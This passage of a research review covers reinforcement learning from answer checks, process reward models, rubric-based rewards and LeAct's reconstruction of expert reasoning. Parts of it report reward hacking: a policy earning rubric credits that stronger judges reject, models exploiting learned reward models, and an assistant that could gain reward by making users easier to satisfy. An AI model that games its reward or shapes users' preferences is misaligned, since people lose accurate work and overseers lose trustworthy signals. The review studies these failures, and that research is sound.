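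Zero successes in 1,024 attempts at each of 32 problems is still consistent with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 11,000. But the training didn't have to find such rare successes, because it rewarded shortcuts on easier problems, where successes did occur. Those shortcuts then made the harder problems solvable.

The shortcuts appeared late in training. At first, the model mainly got better at single steps. Macros became more common from about iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500, and parallel contractions came later still. A researcher who stopped at iteration 4,000 would have seen only a model that had become more reliable at what it already did. By the end, most of the macros the model used had also appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was building up a stock of shortcuts rather than finding them by luck on individual problems.

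#### Why failures helped

The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which, like STaR, keeps the successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce them. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. The model trained this way tried plenty of unfamiliar steps, but most of them broke the rules.

This is probably because rejection fine-tuning trains the model on everything in a successful attempt, including any illegal step that didn't prevent success. GRPO compares successes with failures, so an illegal step becomes less likely if it appears in a larger share of failures than of successes, even if some successes contain it.

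#### What the pretraining had to contain

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining text. When contractions were rare, the model never reliably discovered shortcuts. Raising the number of contractions to match a more successful version didn't help much when they were scattered among the expansions. The model needed to have seen runs of contractions before reward could teach it to compress them.

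An engineering handbook may contain every rule that a designer uses. If the result carries over to expert work, a model that has read those rules only in isolation would learn to combine them less easily than one that has read some connected chains of reasoning, even aimless ones.

#### How far the result goes

The 256-token limit complicates the claim that the model went beyond its base model. Problems above level 1 were too long to solve one step at a time within the limit, so failing them doesn't show that the base model couldn't understand them. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of them that way. It would still have needed help, since it failed six of the 16 level 1 problems in 1,024 attempts even though a solution fitted within the limit.

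It is also unclear whether the model saw the target letter. Abdulsalam and colleagues write in an appendix that it did, but in their main text that it saw only the expanded word. If it did see the target, it could have earned the reward by writing that letter straight away, and that leap would count as a valid macro. The model's steady reuse of the same macros across problems suggests that it didn't do this, but confirmation would be useful.

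A second experiment, with the pretrained model Qwen3-4B, avoids that worry. The model had to simplify logic circuits whose gate names had been replaced with meaningless tokens. It first learned from demonstrations what each gate does and how to remove one gate at a time. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers within 128 tokens. Of 160 circuits that were too long to solve one gate at a time, the trained model solved 57 within 16 attempts, and every intermediate step was valid. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts.

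The shortcuts partly generalised to new variable names. In the table, $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both", so $Y\oplus Y$ is always false.

| Shortcut (none demonstrated) | Required during GRPO training? | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| $X\oplus(Y\oplus Y)\to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X\wedge(Y\oplus\neg Y)\to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X\vee(Y\oplus Y)\to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
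| $(X\wedge Y)\vee X\to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

The first three shortcuts work because part of the expression is always true or always false, so the model can ignore it. The model extended this idea to a case it had never needed in training. It never used the last shortcut, which relies on a different idea. Qwen3-4B had presumably read about Boolean algebra in pretraining, and disguising the gates makes that knowledge harder to use but doesn't remove it. The circuits are therefore weaker evidence than the 20-letter language that the shortcuts were absent from the training text, but they are better evidence that such shortcuts can generalise.

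### Gains that losses hide

Three other studies from 2026 returned to ordinary maths problems and looked at what happens to individual problems when pass@k falls.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Suqin Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that the total is misleading. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, a rough estimate of the chance of success per attempt is 1/8, which puts pass@256 for that problem at almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts more alike, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. Most updates in standard training go to such problems, so a fall in the total doesn't establish that the model learned nothing new.

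To check, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems and tracked its results on 976 problems from other sets. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 of these problems and had solved the other 711 at least once. At the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

Some of these changes are due to chance. A problem with a small, unchanged success rate can easily yield one success in one test and none in the other, and either order is equally likely. Chance should therefore produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses that rest on a single success, but there were 21 such gains, out of 38 in total, and 61 such losses. Five successes in one test and none in the other would be much stronger evidence of a real change, since such a one-sided split would happen only about 3% of the time if nothing had changed.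 Only three of the gains meet that standard, compared with 32 of the losses. The losses are clearly real, but there is little evidence that standard training helped solve new problems.

Suqin Yuan and colleagues' other experiment is more persuasive. They updated the model only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder test sets. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, but here each wrong answer scored −1, so training made the model's repeated mistakes less likely and other answers more likely. The model could already solve many of these problems occasionally, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row 66% of the time.

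They then built a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three test sets, it scored within half a point of the base model, while a standard method lost 4 to 10 points. Because each method was trained only once, the safest conclusion is that the new method prevents most of the loss seen with the standard one.

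Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss to borderline problems, those that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Training groups seldom contain a correct attempt at such a problem. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same network, and the rare solution can disappear before training ever rewards it. As a remedy, Zhou sampled eight attempts from the base model for each problem. If all eight failed, training held the model close to its original behaviour on that problem instead of applying GRPO. Averaged over three runs, the results on new competition problems were:

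| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base (Qwen2.5-7B) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with protection | 29.0% | 73.0% |

Zhou says the remedy preserves solutions the base model already had and doesn't discover new ones. Yet pass@256 ended up 4 points above the base model's. Both can be true if solutions the base model found once in 1,000 attempts became somewhat more common.

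However, the evidence that the losses fall on borderline problems has a flaw. Zhou reports that in a separate test on 3,000 problems, GRPO lost an average of 654 borderline problems but only 201 problems overall. The overall count should include the borderline problems, so at least one of the counts is wrong. The table doesn't depend on either count.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report the largest gains. In each of three rounds, they sample 256 attempts to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, give the model a few worked solutions to some of those problems, and then run GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Averaged over five models and three test sets, their method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

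A teacher model wrote the worked solutions, only 20 to 43 per round, but the *s1* and *LIMO* experiments showed that a small set of demonstrations can have a large effect. Cai and colleagues didn't test the demonstrations without the reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much the reward contributed. They do establish that a little demonstrated reasoning, in the right place, can supply reasoning for answer-based training to reinforce.

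Qwen3-8B was an exception to their average. Ordinary RLVR with no teacher raised its pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. This suggests that answer checks alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve, though the baseline is suspicious. Another of their starting models, which had learned from R1's reasoning, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt. That is so low for such a model that its answers may have been cut off before it finished. If Qwen3-8B's answers were also cut off, some of its improvement could come from learning to finish sooner.

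### Looking inside the model

Pass@k measures what comes out of a model. A different approach is to look for new reasoning in its internal activity.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers scored each feature on how strongly and selectively it responded to words typical of reasoning. They then trained copies of a small Qwen maths model on easy, medium or hard problems and counted the features whose score rose under one difficulty but not the others. Easy problems produced 5 such features, medium 4, and hard 35, and the researchers describe those from hard problems as "qualitatively new".

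A feature counted as "emerging" if its score rose during training, which doesn't show that it was absent from the base model. Nor did a burst of emerging features mean better reasoning, since training on hard problems produced such a burst but worked worst. The model scored 65.0% on a standard maths test after that training, compared with 72.2% after training on the full set. Some of the features that hard problems strengthened responded to the letters that label points in geometry, or to typesetting commands. In one rewarded attempt at a geometry problem, the model wrote the answer, 40, with no reasoning.

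In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) conclude the opposite, that RLVR changed a model's output but not how it represents reasoning errors internally. They studied 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from its training on answer checks. At each checkpoint, they planted mistakes in solutions to school-level maths problems, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained a simple classifier to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, with no trend. The same kind of classifier could easily tell early checkpoints from late ones using activity at the final answer (0.93), but could barely do so using activity during the reasoning.

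That is a careful result about a narrow ability, noticing wrong sums. A model could find new ways to solve problems while its handling of wrong sums stayed the same. The earliest checkpoint also came 200 steps into the reinforcement learning, so the study can't detect earlier changes. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which Bangera and Gupta take as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The high starting figure supports their claim but the rise doesn't, though it is small, at about three problems out of 128.

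The two studies don't really contradict each other, since one tracked features linked to reasoning words in a maths model and the other tracked a general model's detection of arithmetic errors. Neither compared a model's internals before and after training taught it to solve a problem it couldn't solve before. For now, the steps the model writes in the 20-letter language are better evidence of new reasoning than anything found inside a network.

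### Facts and the word "new"

Part of this dispute is the factual question of whether answer-based training lets a model solve problems that its base model can't, given the same number of attempts and the same limit on output length. With ordinary recipes, 7-billion-parameter models mostly lose the ability to solve more problems than they gain. Recipes that concentrate on unsolved problems, protect rare solutions or run for longer do better, but it isn't settled how much of their improvement comes from solving new problems and how much from losing fewer old ones. A decisive experiment would use a model with known pretraining text, no teacher solutions, a long and repeated training run, an output limit that lets both models finish, and a check of the reasoning as well as the answer. Abdulsalam and colleagues come closest, but they use a language far simpler than mathematics.

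The remaining disagreement is about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues treat a solution as already present if the base model writes it about once in a thousand attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues call a shortcut new if the model had seen only its parts. Both agree that the base model supplies those parts, so more data wouldn't settle the disagreement. The windmill proof combines a rotating line, a count of points on each side and a half-turn. Each is familiar to a good school student, and the discovery was to put them together. If combining familiar steps doesn't count as new reasoning, then the contestants who solved the problem did no new reasoning, and neither did the AI systems that have since found proofs of open problems. Those systems' training mixed so many methods, though, that their success can't be credited to answer checks alone.

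In practice, the number of attempts a user can make matters more than whether training created new reasoning or favoured what was there. A mathematician with an automatic proof checker can run 1,024 attempts and keep the one that works, so a base model that only rarely produces a correct solution is already useful, and training that erases rare solutions does harm. An engineer who has to test real brackets may get only three attempts. Raising the chance of success from one in a thousand to one in two would make the model far more useful to that engineer, even if the base model could have produced every successful design.

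## Rewarding individual steps and expert judgements of quality

When tests are expensive or no answer key exists, someone can instead grade each step of the reasoning or the quality of the finished result. Experts can often judge work even when they can't explain how to produce it, so their judgements might teach a model things that no expert has written down.

### How a process reward model works

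Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example of what an answer check misses. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? A model trained only on final answers wrote, in essence:

1. 3 × 2 = 6, so he uses 6 masks a day.
2. There are 2 days in a day, so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks.

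The answer is right and earns full marks, but the reason given in the second step is nonsense.

A process reward model is a language model trained to detect this. People mark the steps of many solutions as right or wrong, and the model learns to predict each mark from the problem and everything written so far. Suppose it gives the first step a 97% chance of being right and the second a 10% chance. Multiplying these gives the whole solution a score of about 10%. Another attempt, which calculates that two days at 6 masks a day makes 12, might get 97% and 95%, for a score of 92%. A developer can use these scores to pick the best of many attempts, or train the model that writes the solutions by rewarding it after every step.

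*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the name "process reward model" for two kinds of model. Some predict whether a step is correct, while others predict whether the attempt will eventually reach the right answer. The two predictions differ sharply for the step "2 days in a day", which is wrong but leads straight to the right answer, 12.

### Two early comparisons

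Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems. They measured how often a model's final answer was wrong and how often people found a wrong step in solutions with right answers. Each system wrote 96 attempts per problem, then chose one by majority vote or with a learned reward model. The reward model was either a process reward model or an outcome reward model, which learns to predict whether the final answer is right.

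| Training | How the system chose an attempt | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer checks | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
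| Rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Copying, then rewards from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training with answer checks produced nearly as many correct answers as training on human solutions, but many more wrong steps. The wrong-step figures are rough. The 19.8%, for example, would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on an error and 31.7% if one was enough. Uesato and colleagues also count imitating human solutions as process feedback, so the comparison is partly between demonstrations and training signals.

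The sixth row is the most relevant to expert reasoning. That system was given five worked solutions and no human marks on steps, yet only 5.5% of its solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. Its reward model was trained on final answers alone. In a separate check, the judgements of such a model matched people's marks on steps more often (85%) than they matched the answer labels used to train it (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, because in mathematics wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

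*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared reward models at OpenAI on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Annotators marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. They knew the final answers but did not see worked solutions, because those might have biased them towards one approach. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current reward model rated highly, since these had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

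The reward model then picked one solution per problem from many attempts, and its choice had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and maths exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. Lightman and colleagues did not train the solution-writing model on the reward model's scores, so their result is about choosing among samples. They graded the chosen solutions only by their answers. They think Uesato and colleagues found a smaller benefit because that study had far fewer labels, covering 1,560 solutions.

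Both projects' labels suit finished solutions better than thinking in progress. Uesato and colleagues told labellers to count a step as a major mistake if the solver would have to undo it to reach the solution. By that rule, trying to peel off the outer points in the windmill problem is a mistake, even if giving up on that approach helps the solver. Lightman and colleagues labelled steps only up to the first mistake, so their labels contain no examples of recovery. Multiplying the step scores also penalises long solutions, because a solution with 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, scores 36%.

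A solution can also avoid mistakes without getting closer to an answer. In an early phase of Lightman and colleagues' labelling, people chose among possible next steps, and the solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress.

### Labels without labellers

Marking steps by hand is slow and needs skilled people. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic test. A model continues the solution from a given step $N$ times, and a program checks the final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ against the right one, $a^*$. The step's label is then

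$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j=a^*),$$

the share of continuations that succeed. In a simpler version, the label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and the simpler labels. Rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model after each step raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while rewards from an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8%. On MATH, step rewards raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.0%, and outcome rewards raised it to 31.3%.

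But these labels measure whether the continuations succeed, so they turn a process reward back into an outcome signal. A nonsensical step like "2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12" gets a perfect label because nearly every continuation will give the correct answer, 12. The opposite error, giving a good step a low label, is worse for expert reasoning. Suppose "Choose a balanced line" is the key idea in a hard solution, but the model that continues from it can finish only 5% of the time. There is then about a two-thirds chance that all eight continuations fail and the key idea gets a 0.

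In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team trained reward models on three kinds of label. They tested how well the models could choose the best of eight solutions and find the first mistake in a solution.

| Source of the labels | Examples | Right answers when choosing from eight | Score for finding the first mistake (out of 100) |
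|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (Lightman and colleagues' data) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three rank in the opposite order on the two tests. None beat a majority vote (66.2%) at choosing answers, but human labels were much better for finding mistakes, even with fewer examples. The difference was greatest for solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. Among 259 such solutions to olympiad-level problems, a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels found the mistake in 1.2%, compared with 28.2% for one trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues raised the share to 56.0% by keeping only the examples where the automatic method and a model judge agreed on the mistake's location.

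They also found that several public process reward models had drifted towards scoring answers rather than steps. Four of them gave the lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Developers had tuned these models based on how well they picked right answers, which encourages this drift.

Automatic labels can still be useful, since they show roughly where an attempt started to fail. They turn the answer check into a signal for each step, and the gains on GSM8K and MATH suggest that this helps training. But they add no expert judgement about whether a step makes sense. PRIME, another method Yang and colleagues describe, has the same limit because it derives step rewards from outcome labels, without separate step labelling.

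Answer checks can also give step-level information if attempts start partway through a known solution. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, first gave a model most of a correct solution and rewarded it for finishing. They then moved the starting point back towards the beginning and mixed the starting points in training. This method averaged 65.6% on eight reasoning tests, compared with 61.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. It needs demonstrations, but a published proof might be enough. A model that had practised finishing the windmill proof from its second line would at least succeed more often when it happened to write the first line itself.

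### DeepSeek's objections and written criticism

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 but dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a model trained against a learned reward model inevitably finds ways to exploit it, so the reward model needs retraining, which takes more compute. The researchers add that their failure doesn't show the approach can't work.

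Later work has made some progress on each of these problems. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a system called StepWiser, which sets the boundaries between steps by using a language model to divide the reasoning into chunks that each serve one purpose. A chunk such as "try removing the outer points" is closer to what an expert would judge than a single line of algebra.

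Many researchers now check whether a step is right with verifiers that write out their criticism before giving a verdict. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of finding the first mistake, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The team's own best reward model, which gives scores without written analysis, scored 78.3. The models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that checking a step can take as much thought as writing one.

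Such a verifier may not need step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a verifier only for correctly predicting whether a solution's outcome is right. Accurate criticism of the steps leads to correct predictions more often, so training reinforces it. This works only if the outcome depends on the steps being valid. In the face-mask solution it does not, so a verifier that flags "2 days in a day" and therefore predicts that the answer is wrong loses its reward.

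A judge can also reach the right verdict with worthless criticism, since guessing between two answers will pick the better one half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) therefore trains the criticism itself to match human critiques, but notes that good ones are difficult and expensive to collect. To get more use out of a small number of human critiques, *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts reusable criteria from them and applies those criteria to examples that have only a verdict. It reports consistent improvements on seven tests of reward models.

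Another approach tests whether the criticism helps. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) has a model revise its answer after reading a critique, and one of its rewards is 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if it is about the same and 0 if it is worse. Since the model might improve its answer while ignoring the critique, another reward also depends on whether the critique found a real weakness and whether the revision fixed it. However, a language model makes all of these judgements, which leaves open how to check them.

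*R2-Write* (2026), which trains models to reflect and revise while writing, limits exploitation by rewarding good reflection only when the final text also scores above zero. This prevents a model from being rewarded for impressive reasoning that leads to a bad text, but it doesn't help if the judge also overrates the text. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids a learned judge by having a program check that each step obeys declared rules about its inputs and outputs. This check is hard to fool, but it can't catch a bad step that obeys every rule.

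### Turning expert criteria into a reward

A medical answer or an engineering report may have no single right result to check. In that case an expert can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and training uses the total as its reward. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), one version of the reward is

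$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric gives a weight of 1.0 to telling them to call an ambulance (essential), 0.7 to asking about breathlessness (important), and 0.3 to explaining possible causes (optional). An answer that only tells them to call an ambulance scores $1.0/2.0=0.5$. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance gets the same score, $(0.7+0.3)/2.0=0.5$. The researchers found that fixed weights like these can be brittle. They got their best results by showing a judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating.

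They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians had written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating without guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
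| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rewards based on physicians' criteria, or rubrics, worked much better than copying expert answers. A model could also extract equally useful rubrics from a finished answer, so experts may not always have to write them. Rubric rewards beat comparing an attempt with a reference answer by only about 3 to 4 points. The test also used rubrics, which favours a model trained on them, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and marked the test. On multiple-choice science questions, where the judge's preferences matter much less, rubrics improved on unguided ratings by up to 7% in relative terms.

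The choice of judge mattered a great deal. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, then had three leading models re-mark the answers. Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising while the other judges' marks levelled off. Every 25 updates, the researchers checked which criteria the model had newly met according to its training judge. The share of these that all three other judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

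Some of that rise could happen without the model learning to fool the judge, because once real improvement slows, a larger share of the new credits will come from the judge's random errors. But the model also lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench between updates 200 and 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving. With that judge, the rejected share was 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, and it didn't grow.

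Both judges mistakenly gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, accepted claims that an answer only implied, and treated a mention of the right topic as the exact point required. An expert can make some of these errors less likely by splitting compound criteria, but only if someone anticipates the errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without consulting other judges, when training had stopped helping. They compared the probability a model assigned to its rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. A shrinking difference suggests that the model has learned the criteria and no longer needs them in its instructions. Within each training run, this measure correlated with the stronger judges' marks at 0.91 to 0.97.

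### What experts recognise but can't list

Even after training with the stronger judge, leading models that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while leading models without the rubric preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded including particular points, which encouraged longer answers with more claims.

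This is the closest these studies come to evidence on a basic limit of rubrics. Like Polanyi's witness, an expert may recognise what they can't describe, but a rubric contains only the criteria someone stated, and training a model to meet them can worsen any quality they leave out. The experiment doesn't isolate tacit knowledge, however. Accuracy and conciseness are easy to name, so a more careful rubric author could have included them, and the judges without rubrics were language models rather than experts.

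Asking experts only which of two answers is better would let them apply standards they haven't stated. But a model trained to predict their choices may learn the wrong reasons for them. Gunjal and colleagues note that preference-based reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and need large numbers of comparisons. They also found that rubrics helped judges prefer practitioner-approved answers to altered versions, especially when the judge was a small model. However, the researchers had deliberately edited the altered versions to be worse, and flaws introduced this way are probably easier to state than ones an expert merely senses.

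Critiques of particular answers may offer a middle way. An engineer who can't list what makes a good bracket may still be able to say that a particular one will be hard to inspect for cracks. The method in *EnGRICH* could turn that remark into a criterion for other designs. Prompting similarly helped the surgeons in the teaching study recall more steps, though not all of them. A good test would be to train one model on experts' choices and another on rubrics written by the same experts, then have different experts compare the results blind.

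### The safety argument and its cost

Some researchers favour judging the process even where outcomes are available. Stuhlmüller and Byun's *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), written at the research organisation Ought while it was building an AI research assistant, argues for this using the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts, without having launched similar telescopes to see which failed. Many important tasks, such as setting policy or forecasting decades ahead, are similar because their outcomes arrive too late to train on.

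Stuhlmüller and Byun's other reason is that a capable system rewarded for outcomes will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction, which could get more reward by making users easier to satisfy. If people instead reward each action on its merits when the assistant proposes it, the assistant gets no extra reward for changing their preferences later. A person can still consider a step's long-term effects when approving it, but the system has no incentive to bring about effects that nobody approved. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* traces the idea mainly to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and notes that it is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

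The protection is incomplete if a learned model replaces the person, because the system can still gain by writing steps that the model scores highly even though they aren't good. The protection also depends on whether the written steps determine what the system does.

In mathematics, Lightman and colleagues found that judging steps also improved performance, so developers would not have to give up performance for safety. They don't know whether this holds in other fields. Stuhlmüller and Byun are less optimistic about performance. They concede that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any one measure, and that in vision and language such systems had overtaken more structured ones. A commenter on their post argued that limited human attention might be better spent on specifying the outcome well.

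The main drawback is that judges can reward only what they understand. Uesato and colleagues point out that a program can improve a computer chip's layout using measurements of its area and power consumption, whereas judging each placement would take expert knowledge. A judge who doesn't understand a step may mark it down even if it is right. For example, experts marking each of AlphaGo Zero's moves would probably have steered it away from some of the unfamiliar moves it came to play. Uesato and colleagues suggest training the judges or giving them AI assistance. Either could help judges recognise more of the right steps, but those using an AI assistant would have to decide whether to trust its explanation of a step they couldn't follow themselves.

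## Reconstructing unwritten reasoning from what experts did

Experts have little time to judge a model's work, but many already record their own decisions. Chess players write down their moves, programmers keep a history of their changes, and engineers save each revision of a drawing. A model can propose the thinking missing from these records, and training can favour proposals that make the expert's choice more likely. Choosing among the proposals is difficult because nobody has the expert's real reasoning to compare them with.

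### Scoring a proposed line of reasoning

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, use a simple score. If $x$ is the situation, $y$ the expert's action and $z$ the proposed reasoning, the score is

$$\Delta=\log p(y\mid x,z)-\log p(y\mid x).$$

The first term measures how likely the model is to choose the expert's action after reading $z$. The second measures how likely it is to choose that action after the reasoning it would have written on its own. A positive score means $z$ makes the expert's action more likely than the model's own reasoning does.

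The score follows from treating the reasoning as a hidden variable. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(z\mid x,y)}{p(z\mid x)}=\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)},$$

and $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the right-hand side. Reasoning that doubles the chance of the expert's action therefore becomes twice as probable once we know what the expert did.

In the 16/64 example, suppose an expert wrote 1/4. The model gives that answer 70% of the time overall and always gives it after dividing correctly, so correct division scores $\log(1/0.7)=0.36$. Crossing out the sixes also always gives 1/4, so it gets the same score. A second fraction, such as 16/62, would distinguish the two methods because they give different answers for it.

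Some experts vary their choices on purpose. Suppose a poker expert in a certain position folds 75% of the time and calls 25% of the time. Left to itself, the model folds 40% of the time, calls 40% and raises 20%. After reading one explanation, it folds 80% of the time and calls 20%. Averaged over the expert's choices, the explanation scores

$$0.75\log\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.25\log\frac{0.2}{0.4}=0.35.$$

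An explanation that made the model fold every time would do terribly, because the expert sometimes calls.

### Poker solvers and a robot arm

Yang and colleagues turned this score into a training loop:

1. Give the model a situation and a rough description of the expert's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and have it write eight explanations.
2. Score each explanation against four pieces of reasoning that the model writes without seeing the strategy.
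3. Keep the best two, provided their scores are positive.
4. Fine-tune the model to write those explanations from the situation alone, followed by the expert's exact probabilities. Then repeat, for up to three rounds.

Most of the experts were solvers, programs that calculate a near-unbeatable strategy for a game by playing it against themselves many times. The games were several versions of Leduc Hold'em (a miniature poker), Liar's Dice, and Flop Hold'em, a larger poker game with about a billion distinct situations.

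The researchers compared LeAct with two other ways of training the same model, Qwen3-8B. Direct imitation fine-tuned it on the solver's strategy with no reasoning. Expert iteration had the model reason without seeing the strategy, then kept the attempts that came closest to it. In the smaller games, all three methods trained on situations from across the whole game. The table gives their errors, measured by how much a perfect opponent could gain against the trained model (or a similar measure for three players):

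| Game | Situations | Direct imitation | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, small deck | 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc, medium deck | 47,040 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc, large deck | 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Three-player Leduc | 13,878 | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

Direct imitation did best in the small and medium versions of Leduc, probably because the model could memorise the solver's strategy. LeAct did best in the other three games.

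Situations missing from the training data are a better test of reasoning. For Flop Hold'em, the researchers held back 20,000 situations for testing. For Leduc, they trained on the 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and tested on the 3, 5, 7, 9 and jack. They also tested the method on stacking blocks with a simulated robot arm, using successful runs by three leading language models as the expert data. For that test, they held out 20 tasks that none of those models had solved.

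| Held-out test | Before these methods (cold start) | Direct imitation | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flop Hold'em: distance from the solver (lower is better) | 0.0321 | 0.0145 | 0.0053 | 0.0019 |
| Leduc with new cards: distance from the solver | 2.462 | 2.110 | 2.071 | 0.716 |
| Block stacking: share of blocks placed (higher is better) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The distance is the average logarithm of the ratio of the solver's probability for an action to the model's, weighted by how often the solver takes that action. In Leduc, LeAct's distance of 0.716 means that its model typically gave the solver's choice about half the probability the solver did, compared with about an eighth for expert iteration. LeAct therefore transferred to the new cards much better than the alternatives, but still not well. The distances in Flop Hold'em are tiny for every method because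 many positions have an obvious best move.

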